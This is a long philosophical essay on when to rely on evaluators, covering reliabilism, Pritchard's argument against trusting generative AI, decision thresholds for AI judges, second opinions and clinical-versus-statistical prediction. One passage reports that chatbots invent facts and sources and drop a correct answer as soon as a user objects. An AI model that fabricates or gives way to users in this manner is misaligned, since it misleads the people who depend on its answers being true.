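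A reliabilist could reply that reliably formed true beliefs are valuable in themselves, as a kind of contact with reality. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn answer that forming one belief unreliably now might lead to many reliably formed true beliefs later, so the problem returns. They instead recommend epistemic utilitarianism, the view that we should form beliefs in whatever way most promotes true belief across the whole community.

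An epistemic utilitarian has no minimum standard of reliability and chooses whichever option has the best results, so being better than the alternatives is enough. But the most accurate source doesn't always produce the best results. Suppose an official body answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, but only 30% of people listen to it. A popular doctor is right 80% of the time, and 70% of people listen to him. If everyone else guesses, promoting the official body leaves 63.5% of people's answers correct, and promoting the doctor leaves 71% correct. An epistemic utilitarian who could promote only one would choose the doctor, even though he is less accurate.

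A reliabilist might defend the threshold as a useful rule. People can rarely tell in advance which of their unreliably formed beliefs will have good effects, so avoiding all such beliefs may lead them to more true beliefs in the long run. This seems plausible for someone deciding what to believe, but less so for a health ministry that is choosing between messengers and has good evidence about how the public will respond to each.

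In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2004), Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout offer another way to pursue truth without a fixed threshold. They evaluate reasoning strategies instead of individual beliefs. Their theory, strategic reliabilism, holds that good reasoners use their limited mental effort efficiently, tackling problems that matter with strategies that are reliable in many situations. We therefore compare a strategy with its rivals on accuracy, the effort required and the importance of the problems it would solve.

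Suppose a referee has ten hours and ten manuscripts. A careful reading takes five hours and gives the right verdict 95% of the time, while a quick one takes an hour and is right 80% of the time. She can expect 1.9 correct verdicts if she reads two manuscripts carefully, and 8 if she reads all ten quickly. If one manuscript matters far more than the others, she could read it carefully and use the remaining five hours to read five others quickly. Counting only the value of correct verdicts, this is better than reading all ten quickly if that manuscript is more than about 21 times as important as each of the others.

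This view fits choosing an evaluator because it beats the alternatives better than the other views so far. But the best strategy may still be a poor one. If the most cost-effective way to forecast exchange rates is right 52% of the time, that gives us a reason to use it when we must make a forecast, but not a reason to believe what it predicts.

### Pritchard's case against trusting AI

Trust may require something other than a high success rate. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that generative AI is usually accurate but argues that we still shouldn't trust it. He considers trust in people and trust in objects separately.

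We can rely on people without trusting them. For example, we can rely on a slapdash tax adviser if his boss regularly checks his work. Pritchard also borrows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution very well because it is her job. Her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out that she didn't believe it. He concludes that a trustworthy informant must at least believe what she says. He thinks generative AI can't believe its output because it doesn't understand it, though he acknowledges that some disagree. If he is right, we can't trust a chatbot in this personal sense any more than we can trust a thermometer, however accurate it is.

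We might still trust a chatbot as we trust a parachute. Pritchard requires safety for this kind of trust. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to happen. Someone dangling off the side of a building isn't safe from a fatal fall, even if he never loses his grip, whereas someone watching television in the penthouse is. A belief is safe if it is true in the most similar situations where you form it by the same method.

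A belief can be very likely to be true without being safe. If you hold one of ten million lottery tickets and conclude from the odds that it has lost, your chance of being wrong is only one in ten million. Pritchard says that you still don't know it has lost, because a few balls falling differently would have made you wrong. But you can find out from a respected newspaper, because its staff take great care to print the right numbers, even though newspapers probably misprint lottery results more often than once in ten million times.

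Pritchard makes the same point with a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails on every jump. He calls it reliable but unsafe, and thinks generative AI is similar. AI sometimes invents facts and sources, and it can describe one image accurately but get another badly wrong even though the two look identical to people. It also usually withdraws a false answer as soon as a user objects. Pritchard takes this as evidence of what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", a lack of concern for whether an answer is true. Human experts also make mistakes, but they are usually trying to get things right.

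A source can't meet Pritchard's standard just by being better than the alternatives. A chatbot might make fewer mistakes than any available human and still make them too easily. The standard is absolute, but no success rate below 100% would guarantee that a source meets it.

He allows that we can gain knowledge by using generative AI if we also have independent support for its output. On his view, our mathematician can't learn that the central lemma is false just by trusting the model that rejected it. But if the model points to a particular step, she may be able to check that step in an afternoon, even though checking the whole proof would take months.

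The parachute example is weaker than it looks. Pritchard says skydivers carry a reserve so that they can't easily end up without a working parachute, but a reserve also makes the jump more reliable. If each parachute fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one jump in 10,000. To separate safety from reliability, we could compare the flawed parachute with a model that normally opens with ease, except that one in a hundred has a hidden factory fault and never opens. A skydiver making a single jump would have little reason to prefer either. If the flawed parachute failed only once in a thousand jumps, she should choose it.

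Pritchard also says that reliance is appropriate only when the outcome is safe, which seems too strong. If the plane is on fire and the flawed parachute is the only one on board, the skydiver should use it. She would rely on it because the alternative is worse, without having to trust it.

Other philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety at all. Turri quotes Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, who compare knowledge to other achievements that could easily have gone wrong, such as a horse winning by a nose. The generality problem matters here too. A chatbot probably gives false answers much more easily when asked for a legal citation from memory than when asked to copy a date from a document, yet both are uses of generative AI. An argument about generative AI as a whole may therefore be too broad to establish whether a particular use is safe.

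### Reliance without moral trust

Pritchard and his critics can agree that a machine doesn't deserve the kind of trust we give to friends. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, say that trust adds an "extra factor" to reliance, such as the goodwill we expect from a doctor on top of medical knowledge. Trust can also be misplaced. Zholia Alemi's patients very likely trusted her, but she practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualifications.

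Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that AI doesn't need the extra factor. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child welfare workers use when someone calls to report mistreatment. Its score is meant to predict whether child welfare services will be involved with the family in the long term. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score, and below it a human screener decides. Ideally, the screener would follow the score when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. They ask us to imagine replacing the tool with a morally perfect person. The screener would be no better at telling the right scores from the wrong ones, because good character doesn't help anyone predict which children are at risk.

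Dorsch and Deroy think moral trust is most useful when we don't know how reliable someone is. You might let your partner cut your hair for the first time because you know he cares about you and will be careful. With an AI system we can often measure reliability directly, so they recommend telling users how reliable it is, for instance with an F1 score.

An F1 score combines a judge's sensitivity with the share of its approvals that are correct. It is twice the number of correct approvals, divided by that number plus all the judge's errors. For the judge in the table, this gives 1,620/1,730, or 0.94, in the pool with 900 correct answers, and 540/710, or 0.76, in the pool with 300. A user who knew only the first score would rely too heavily on the judge in the second pool. Even with the right score, she wouldn't know which verdicts were wrong.

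Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to systems trained on data for which there is a ground truth. This excludes many of the hardest cases, such as a theorem that nobody has checked. Even for the screening tool, the ground truth is imperfect, because records can show whether child welfare services later became involved with a family, which isn't the same as whether a child was mistreated.

On their view, the fact that a tool is better than the alternative can justify some reliance on it. If the screener knows that the tool is better than she is at a certain kind of case, she has reason to give its score more weight there. But above the cut-off, the score alone triggers an investigation. Being slightly better than the average screener doesn't seem enough to justify that, because we still wouldn't know how many families would be investigated for no good reason.

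### Bringing in users and stakes

Many AI systems are too complex for anyone to follow every step that leads to an answer. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, which says that we can still be justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable computational process. Unlike Goldman, they also ask people to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable, so a user in Norman's position would fall short. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, list the four sources of evidence that Durán and Formanek suggest:

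- Verification and validation, which test whether a system works correctly and represents its subject accurately enough.
- Robustness analysis, which examines whether results hold up when conditions or assumptions change.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge.

Schmidt and Blatt think this is a good start but object that it treats reliability as a property of the computer alone. A belief also depends on the person who reads the output. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system will be more cautious. Suppose 100 of 1,000 such labels are wrong. A novice who believes them all will be right 90% of the time. If a trained operator doubts 200 labels, including 80 of the wrong ones, and accepts the other 800, she will be right on 97.5% of those she accepts. The more accurate of two systems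 could be the worse choice for a particular user if its mistakes are harder for that user to spot.

Their other objection is that Durán and Formanek don't say how reliable a process has to be. Schmidt and Blatt suggest that it should at least produce more true beliefs than false ones, and that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. They draw on a well-known example in which you see a long queue at the bank on Friday and decide to come back the next day, because you remember that it opens on Saturdays. If being wrong would cost you a small fine, it seems natural to say you know the bank will be open. If being wrong would be disastrous, you should probably check. Some philosophers think you know just as much in both cases, and that the stakes affect only how you should act. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge this debate, and the argument for a higher threshold for knowledge depends on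 these philosophers being wrong. Even if they are right, we can still demand more evidence before acting when the stakes are higher.

Most users can't assess a system's reliability themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need to know the system's main components, how they interact and what problems the developers expect, and would also assess how well users understand the system's limits. Schmidt and Blatt's example is a rescue robot that makes radiation maps for the police. The map currently works for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

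Schmidt and Blatt's threshold for reliability depends on what could go wrong, however bad the alternatives are, so being better than them isn't enough. For a radiation map, the threshold would be very high. Suppose an officer has to leave a contaminated building by one of two corridors, and her only map falls below that threshold. She isn't justified in believing that either corridor is safe. But if the map is even slightly better than guessing and she has no other information, she should take the corridor with the lower reading.

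## When is it rational to act on the best available evaluator?

Most people who consult an evaluator have other options, such as waiting or asking someone else, unlike the officer who had only two corridors to choose from. Whether the best evaluator is good enough to act on then depends on how good those options are.

Which evaluator to prefer, whether to believe its verdict and whether to act on it are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Killoren imagines a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time. If you know this, you probably aren't justified in believing that the next toss will be heads, but he thinks you ought to bet on heads, at least if you aren't averse to risk. Conversely, a walker might believe that a mushroom is edible, on advice that is right 99 times in 100, and still sensibly decide not to eat it.

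### The action threshold

Suppose an item is good with probability *p*. We can pass it, which means using the theorem, publishing the answer or giving the drug, or we can withhold it. Passing a good item gains *G*, passing a bad one loses *L*, and withholding an item is worth nothing either way. The expected value of passing it is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is positive when *pG* + *pL* is greater than *L*, so we should pass the item only if

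*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*. If they are equal, it is 50%. If the loss from a bad item is nine times the gain from a good one, it is 90%, and at 100 times it is 99.0%. The probability *p* is our estimate after hearing the verdict, so it depends on the base rate as well as on the judge.

The same rule appears in medicine, as advice on when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This equals *H*/(*H* + *B*), which is our formula in different letters. They say that doctors haven't used the rule widely, because its thresholds have typically seemed implausibly different from the ones they apply in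 practice. The rule maximises expected value, so it best suits people who make many such decisions and can absorb an occasional loss. Someone whom a single loss would ruin has reason to set a higher threshold.

The dispute over whether stakes affect what we know, or only how we should act, has a parallel in the philosophy of science. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgments, because evidence is never conclusive and how much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks two old objections to his argument still stand. Richard Jeffrey said a scientist's task is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Isaac Levi said the argument is ambiguous between deciding what to believe and deciding how to act.

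A practical version of this dispute arises in the design of AI judges. When a judge reports a well-founded probability, such as 99.2%, each user can decide whether it is high enough for her purposes. If the judge only prints "approved", it has already applied a threshold, which may suit stakes very different from hers.

### Three judges

Suppose that 95% of items are good and that passing a good item gains 1. Judge A, from the opening section, approves 90% of good items and 20% of bad ones. Judge B approves 95% and 10%, and judge C approves 99% and 40%. When *L* is 100, the value of following A is 0.95 × 0.90 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.20 × 100 = −0.145 per item. The table gives the other results, with counts for 10,000 items.

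| Whom we follow | Good items passed | Bad items passed | Accuracy | Share of passed items that are good | Value per item, *L* = 100 | Value per item, *L* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8,550 | 100 | 89.5% | 98.84% | −0.145 | −1.145 |
| Judge B | 9,025 | 50 | 94.8% | 99.45% | +0.403 | −0.098 |
| Judge C | 9,405 | 200 | 97.1% | 97.92% | −1.060 | −3.060 |
| Nobody, and pass nothing | 0 | 0 | 5.0% | – | 0 | 0 |

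When *L* is 100, the threshold is 99.01%, and only B's approvals exceed it. When *L* is 200, the threshold rises to 99.50%, and B's approvals fall just below it. Using B is still better than using A by more than 1 per item, but passing nothing is better than using either.

Judge C is the most accurate of the three but by far the worst to follow. It makes 295 mistakes in 10,000 items and B makes 525, but C passes 200 bad items, compared with B's 50. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which suits a use where *L* equals *G*. C also has a higher F1 score than B, the measure Dorsch and Deroy recommend, at 0.985 to 0.972.

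How these judges rank depends on the use. If *L* is below about 0.3, we should pass everything without consulting any of them. We should follow C if *L* is between about 0.3 and 2.5, and B if it is between about 2.5 and 180.5. If *L* is above 180.5, we should follow none of them.

Medical statisticians call this calculation net benefit. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) argue that sensitivity and specificity don't tell doctors whether to use a test. They imagine 100 men with raised levels of the protein PSA, 25 of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. Doctors currently biopsy all 100. With a new blood marker, they would biopsy only 72 and find 22 of the cancers.

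If a urologist would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer, finding it is worth nine unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone finds 25 cancers with 75 unnecessary biopsies, which scores 25 − 75/9, or 16.7. Using the marker finds 22 with 50 unnecessary biopsies, which scores 22 − 50/9, or 16.4. So even if this marker were the best one ever found, this urologist would do better without it. But if the urologist would do at most five biopsies per cancer, using the marker scores higher, at 9.5 compared with 6.25 for biopsying everyone.

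Real tests can have this problem too. Vickers and colleagues describe a British comparison of two models for predicting heart disease, in which the newer one, QRISK, did better than the well-established Framingham model. At one widely used cut-off, Framingham's net benefit was zero or negative, so using it was no better than treating nobody.

### Forced and unforced choices

In "The Will to Believe", excerpted in *Unit 2* of an open textbook from Oklahoma State University, William James calls a choice forced if you can't avoid making it. Whether to accept a truth or go without it is a forced choice, whereas you can avoid choosing between going out with your umbrella and going out without it by staying at home.

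If we had to follow either judge A or judge B, as with taking the umbrella or leaving it, we should follow B whatever the stakes. B passes more good items and fewer bad ones, so its advantage per item, 0.0475*G* + 0.005*L*, is always positive. Comparative reliability is enough to settle this forced choice, though B and C are harder to rank because each is better at avoiding one kind of mistake. If we can also pass nothing, B has to beat that option too. How reliable B must be to do so depends on *L* and *G*, not on how bad A is.

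Vickers and colleagues compare this kind of ranking to a wine merchant's choice between two trades. If he has to make one of them, he takes the more profitable one, whether the difference is $1,000 or $100,000. If both would lose money and he doesn't have to trade, he should make neither.

Some systems must always give an answer, but they can fall back on a default. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) describes a system that generates several answers to a question and normally returns the most common one. Its AI judge can override the majority only where the evidence contains the judge's answer and not the majority's. On 30 test questions, the system changed the majority answer 8 times. It never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and it gained two exact matches. Eight changes are too few to establish that overriding is safe. If 30% of such changes did harm, there would still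 be about a 6% chance of seeing no harm in eight changes.

Forcing a judge to choose can also change which version of it looks better. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had AI judges vote four times on each pair of answers, with the order of the answers balanced. Making one model, Qwen, less random led to more 2–2 ties. Settling ties with a coin toss instead of abstaining shifted the estimated effect of reducing randomness on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points. By the action threshold, a coin toss between a right and a wrong answer is worth taking only if a right choice would do more good than a wrong one would do harm.

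We can also build an absolute standard into the judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a method in which the user sets the highest acceptable error rate. This limit applies however bad the other judges are. When the judge's confidence is low, it searches the web for more evidence, and if its confidence is still low, it abstains and flags the case for a person. But the limit counts wrong approvals and wrong rejections together, when it should apply to the most harmful mistakes. In our example, if we required B and C to judge every item and allowed 3% of verdicts to be wrong, C would pass with 2.95% and B would fail with 5.25%, although B is the one to follow when *L* is 100.

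### The cost of doing nothing

A natural objection is that withholding an item usually has a downside. A patient who doesn't get a good drug stays ill, and a hospital that waits for a better scan reader delays diagnoses. James's second example supports this objection, because anyone who declines to pass an item goes without it.

The objection is correct, but the threshold already allows for it if we measure *G* and *L* properly. Djulbegovic and colleagues define the benefit of treatment as the difference between treating a sick patient and leaving the same patient untreated. The harm of doing nothing is therefore already part of *B*, and adding it separately would count it twice.

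Any harm done by inaction raises *G* and so lowers the threshold. When *L* is 200, following B becomes worthwhile if withholding a good item does about 0.11 of harm, on top of the forgone gain of 1. Following A would require about 1.34 of harm. Showing that inaction does some harm is therefore not enough to justify using an evaluator, because the harm must also be large enough.

Suppose our mathematician thinks that building on a false theorem would be nine times as bad as building on a true one would be good. Her threshold for building on a theorem is then a 90% chance that it is true. On the earlier guesses, the theorem is 53% likely to be true after her AI model rejects it. Her colleague's approval would raise that to about 84% if it is as informative as judge A's and he and the model make different mistakes. This is still below 90%, so she shouldn't build on the theorem, even if he is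 the best evaluator she can find.

She could instead do something less risky, such as publishing a result that begins "if this theorem holds". She would then lose much less if the theorem turned out to be false. If she would lose no more from being wrong than she would gain from being right, a 50% chance that the theorem is true would be enough.

### Which alternatives count?

Killoren points out that beating a coin toss doesn't justify acting on intuition, because a better source might exist. The same applies to judge B. When *L* is 100, B does better than A, C and passing nothing, but we shouldn't follow it if a better judge D is available at the same price.

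For most of his paper, Killoren assumes that intuition is the only source of moral information. He admits that if there were another source and intuition routinely clashed with it, the clashes could be a very good reason to think intuition unreliable. So when we leave out an alternative, we can lose evidence about the remaining sources as well as the alternative itself.

A similar problem arises in philosophy of science when we accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. Bas van Fraassen objected that all the available hypotheses may be false, so the winner may be only the best of a bad lot. Peter Lipton replied that we can always compare a hypothesis with its negation, and one of the two must be true. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* answers with the example of a house with a broken lock and missing valuables. "Someone broke in"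 explains these facts and "nobody broke in" explains nothing. In the same way, almost any story that explained them would beat its negation.

Lipton's idea works better for evaluators because we can often estimate the consequences of following nobody, which beat following any of the three judges when *L* was 200. But this comparison only shows whether a judge is better than none, and it can't reveal a judge D that nobody has considered.

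Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, suggests a stricter rule for hypotheses. Before we pick the best explanation, we need certain justified beliefs about all the easily available ones, so we can usually pick one only late in an inquiry. Under a reasonable version for evaluators, an alternative would count if we can expect it to improve our decisions enough to justify the time and money needed to find and use it. A month of a specialist's time would count when we are checking the design of a bridge, but not when we are marking homework.

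Whoever lists the alternatives has a lot of influence over which evaluator looks best. A company selling an AI judge may compare it with one overworked human reviewer and leave out other options, such as using two reviewers, having the AI assist a reviewer, or delaying the decision. The people who choose the evaluator may also not bear the losses from its errors. In the child welfare example from the last section, a wrong score could lead to an investigation of a family that had no say in the choice of tool or its cut-off.

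People also weigh losses and gains differently. Vickers and colleagues quote a urologist who would biopsy a man with a 10% risk of aggressive cancer. He thinks nobody with a risk below 5% should have a biopsy, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and he can't imagine many patients refusing one if their risk were above 20%. Vickers and colleagues argue that researchers needn't know each patient's preferences if they test the whole range of reasonable thresholds. This works well when one option is best across the range. But their marker is better than biopsying everyone only at thresholds above about 11%, so whether to use it depends on the patient's preferences.

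Djulbegovic and colleagues put the patient's values into the formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by a weight. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 1% of the people who take it and prevents 80% of the complications that would otherwise affect 10% of those with a blood clot. If bleeding and complications are equally bad, the threshold for treatment is 0.01/(0.80 × 0.10), or a 12.5% chance of having a clot. For a patient who thinks bleeding is twice as bad as the complications, the threshold is 25%. Knowing more about the drug than the patient does not make the doctor's weight the right one.

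### The price of a second opinion

Instead of acting or abstaining, we can often ask someone else. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision if we use it sensibly. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains the proof and finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published.

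Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the contribution to expected value from taking action *j* when the evidence turns out to be *k*. Someone who looks at the evidence can choose the best action for each result, while someone who doesn't has to choose one action for all of them. Good's theorem follows because

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

If the same action is best whatever the result, deciding with the evidence has the same expected value as deciding without it. Evidence is therefore worth gathering only if it could change what we do.

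Suppose *L* is 200, and we ask A about every item that B approves. If their errors are independent, both judges approve 81.2% of all items correctly and 0.1% wrongly. Passing only the items both approve is therefore worth 0.812 − 0.200, or +0.612 per item, even though neither judge was worth following alone. Since B approves about 91% of items, we could pay A up to 0.67 per opinion and still do at least as well as passing nothing.

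If *L* is only 10, we shouldn't pay A anything. An item that B approves and A rejects is still 95.8% likely to be good, and the threshold is 90.9%, so we should pass it anyway. A second opinion is also worthless if it adds no information to the first. This would happen if A approved 90% of the bad items that B had approved, the same rate at which it approves the good ones.

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) turned this into a rule with two thresholds. Doctors should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only in between. If *L* is 200 and A charges 0.1 for an opinion, the thresholds are 98.04% and 99.88%. An item that B has approved is 99.45% likely to be good, so we should ask A about it. The option to buy a second opinion raises the threshold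 for acting immediately, in this case from 99.50% to 99.88%.

The burden of using a test can change whether it beats the alternatives. To measure that burden, Vickers and colleagues ask how many times doctors would be willing to use the test to find one case if it were perfectly accurate. If doctors would do 30 MRI scans to find one case, they subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the scan's net benefit per patient. At the 20% threshold, their blood marker's advantage over biopsying everyone is 0.0325 per patient, so that advantage would disappear if the marker were as burdensome as a scan.

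Developers of AI judges use a similar rule to save money. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict. The system accepts the service's verdict if the highest probability is above a threshold, and otherwise sends the item to a stronger, more expensive judge. The paper recommends setting the threshold on labelled items from the work the judge will do. Even then, the system accepts any wrong verdict to which the service gives a probability above the threshold. If wrong approvals do much more harm than wrong rejections, it would make sense to set a higher threshold for approvals.

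Good's theorem assumes that we can put an exact probability on everything relevant. Many people can't, and the mathematician's estimate that nine in ten of the theorems hold was only a guess. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs if they follow any of several plausible decision rules. The mathematician could still calculate the value of another opinion for different starting probabilities, such as 70%, 80% and 90%. If the opinion is worth more than its price in every case, she doesn't need to choose one before asking.

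## When do human experts deserve more reliance than rules or machines?

We could calculate what another opinion was worth to the mathematician because we supplied everyone's error rates. People who consult experts rarely have those figures, and many don't look for any evidence. Buckwalter (2014), in *Intuition Fail*, cites a survey for the American College of Surgeons in which 36% of people hadn't reviewed their surgeon's credentials before an operation. Patients spent an average of one hour researching credentials, and eight times as long reading reviews before buying or leasing a car.

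### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. By "novice" he means someone who has no opinions about the subject, or none she trusts enough to test the experts against. He lists five kinds of evidence she might still have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other third-party assessments, signs of bias, and track records.

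A novice can't check many of the claims in an expert's argument. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that quick, polished replies may only show practice at debating. Even at its best, this evidence only bears on which expert is better, because an expert can beat a weak opponent and still be wrong most of the time.

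It seems natural to side with the majority of experts, but a hundred people who repeat one person's opinion add nothing to it. Goldman uses probability theory to show why. Let *H* be the disputed claim, *X* the fact that one expert believes it, and *Y* the fact that a second expert does too. Learning both facts multiplies the odds of *H* by

P(*X* | *H*)/P(*X* | not *H*) × P(*Y* | *X* and *H*)/P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*).

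The ratio on the right is above 1 only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when she is wrong.

Suppose the odds start even and the first expert is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Her opinion multiplies the odds by 4, so the claim becomes 80% likely. The effect of a second expert's agreement depends on how he reached his view:

| How the second expert forms his view | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Probability of the claim |
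|---|---|---|---|
| Works it out independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Reads her reasons critically | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Usually follows her, right or wrong | 90% | 90% | 80% |

If two independent experts of this quality rejected a claim, and a third accepted it along with a hundred uncritical followers, the claim would be 80% likely to be false. Goldman adds that experts who never influence each other have often learned from the same people, so a novice can't assume they are independent.

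Credentials come closer to an absolute standard, since a candidate usually has to pass regardless of how the other candidates do. But they mostly show that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods, which is little reason to rely on that person if the methods don't work. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

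Signs of bias can also help a novice choose between experts. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That is a good reason to prefer the non-profit reports, although companies may also tend to fund research on drugs that already look promising. A lack of bias does not show that an expert knows much about the subject.

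Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Of the five kinds, only they can directly show how often an expert is right. A novice can check parts of a record without being an expert herself, because some questions become easier to answer with time. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, we can tell that a mechanic has fixed a car without knowing how he did it. Once we have identified a few real experts, we can give some weight to their opinions of other experts and to the people they trained.

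A short track record is weaker evidence than it seems, however. Someone who is right 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 20 out of 20 questions correctly. And often there is no record to consult, as Goldman admits. A juror, for example, can't check how often each expert witness has been right.

### Experts against formulas

Once outcomes are known, researchers can compare an expert's record with a formula's. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this comparison famous in a 1954 book. He asked how we should combine the facts we have about a person to predict what will happen to them. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts in her head, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed rule combines them, so the same facts always give the same answer.

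Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the research back to a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

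In 1941 Wittman compared psychiatrists' predictions of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy with those of a 30-item scale. Figures reported by Grove and Meehl imply that the scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. Some of the items were themselves psychiatric impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, so the scale's advantage probably came from how it combined such impressions rather than from avoiding them.

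Meehl found about 20 comparisons of statistical methods with professionals' judgment. Grove and Meehl later judged that the statistical method did at least as well as the professionals in all of them. Bishop and Trout drew on this research for strategic reliabilism, their view that good reasoners use efficient strategies.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the best-known summary. It covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with 617 comparisons between professionals' predictions and a formula's. The predictions included medical diagnoses, success in training, violence and bankruptcy. It excluded studies in which the two methods predicted outcomes for different people, since one might have had easier cases, and studies in which the formula had information that the professionals lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the professionals had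 all the information the formula used and more.

For each study, they took the median difference between the formula and the professionals. Grove and Meehl, who published an early summary of the results, counted a win when the difference was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won in 64 studies, the professionals won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Experience and training made little difference to how the professionals compared.

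These results come from comparing formulas with professionals, so they don't show whether either is accurate enough to rely on. A formula that was right 60% of the time would beat a professional who was right 50% of the time, but few people would want to decide a prisoner's future with either. The counts also don't show which to use when the two tie. Grove and Meehl favor the formulas, which usually cost less, but they give an exception. An automated report on a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician paid $30 an hour could usually interpret the test in 10 to 40 minutes. A clinician who was just as accurate would therefore have cost between $5 and $20.

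### Objections from clinicians

Many professionals have kept using their own judgement. Some worry that a formula based on other clinics' patients won't suit their own. Grove and Meehl reply that if a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians elsewhere, it can lose some accuracy in a new clinic and still beat the clinicians there. The clinic can also check by counting the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases. Their reply is convincing when the formula has a large advantage, but in the 64 studies that ended in a tie, a small loss of accuracy could have made the formula less accurate than the clinicians.

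Other clinicians accept that the formula does better on average but believe that they are exceptions. Grove and Meehl ask us to suppose that only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula. A clinician would then need good evidence that she was one of them, and she can't have it unless she has kept a record of her predictions.

A more philosophical objection is that statistics describe groups, while each patient is unique. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between a six-chamber revolver with one bullet and another with five. He would be foolish to ignore the odds just because he will only play once. They concede a real difficulty in that a patient belongs to many groups with different success rates. This is the generality problem again, and a clinician who relies on her experience of "patients like this one" faces it too.

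Meehl himself described a case in which we should override a formula. Suppose it predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, which the formula has no way to take into account. However, many details can seem as important as a broken leg and turn out not to matter. If a formula is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, a clinician who reverses some of its answers improves on it only if more than half of those answers are wrong. She therefore has to find cases in which the formula errs more than two and a half times as often as usual.

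### What makes an expert's intuition worth trusting?

The research on formulas seems hard to square with cases in which experts plainly know what they are doing. Two psychologists from opposite sides of this dispute, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, tried to settle it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that intuition can become skilled under two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough that the cues people can observe are reliably related to what happens next.
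- People have a chance to learn those regularities, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood tests show it. Infections produce early signs, and a nurse who sees many babies soon finds out which of them were ill. People who pick individual stocks also get plenty of practice and feedback, but publicly available information predicts future prices so poorly that they have almost nothing to learn. They may be just as confident as the nurses, which is why Kahneman and Klein warn against using confidence as a guide.

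Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician whose record of predicting which patients would develop typhoid looked impressive. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted.

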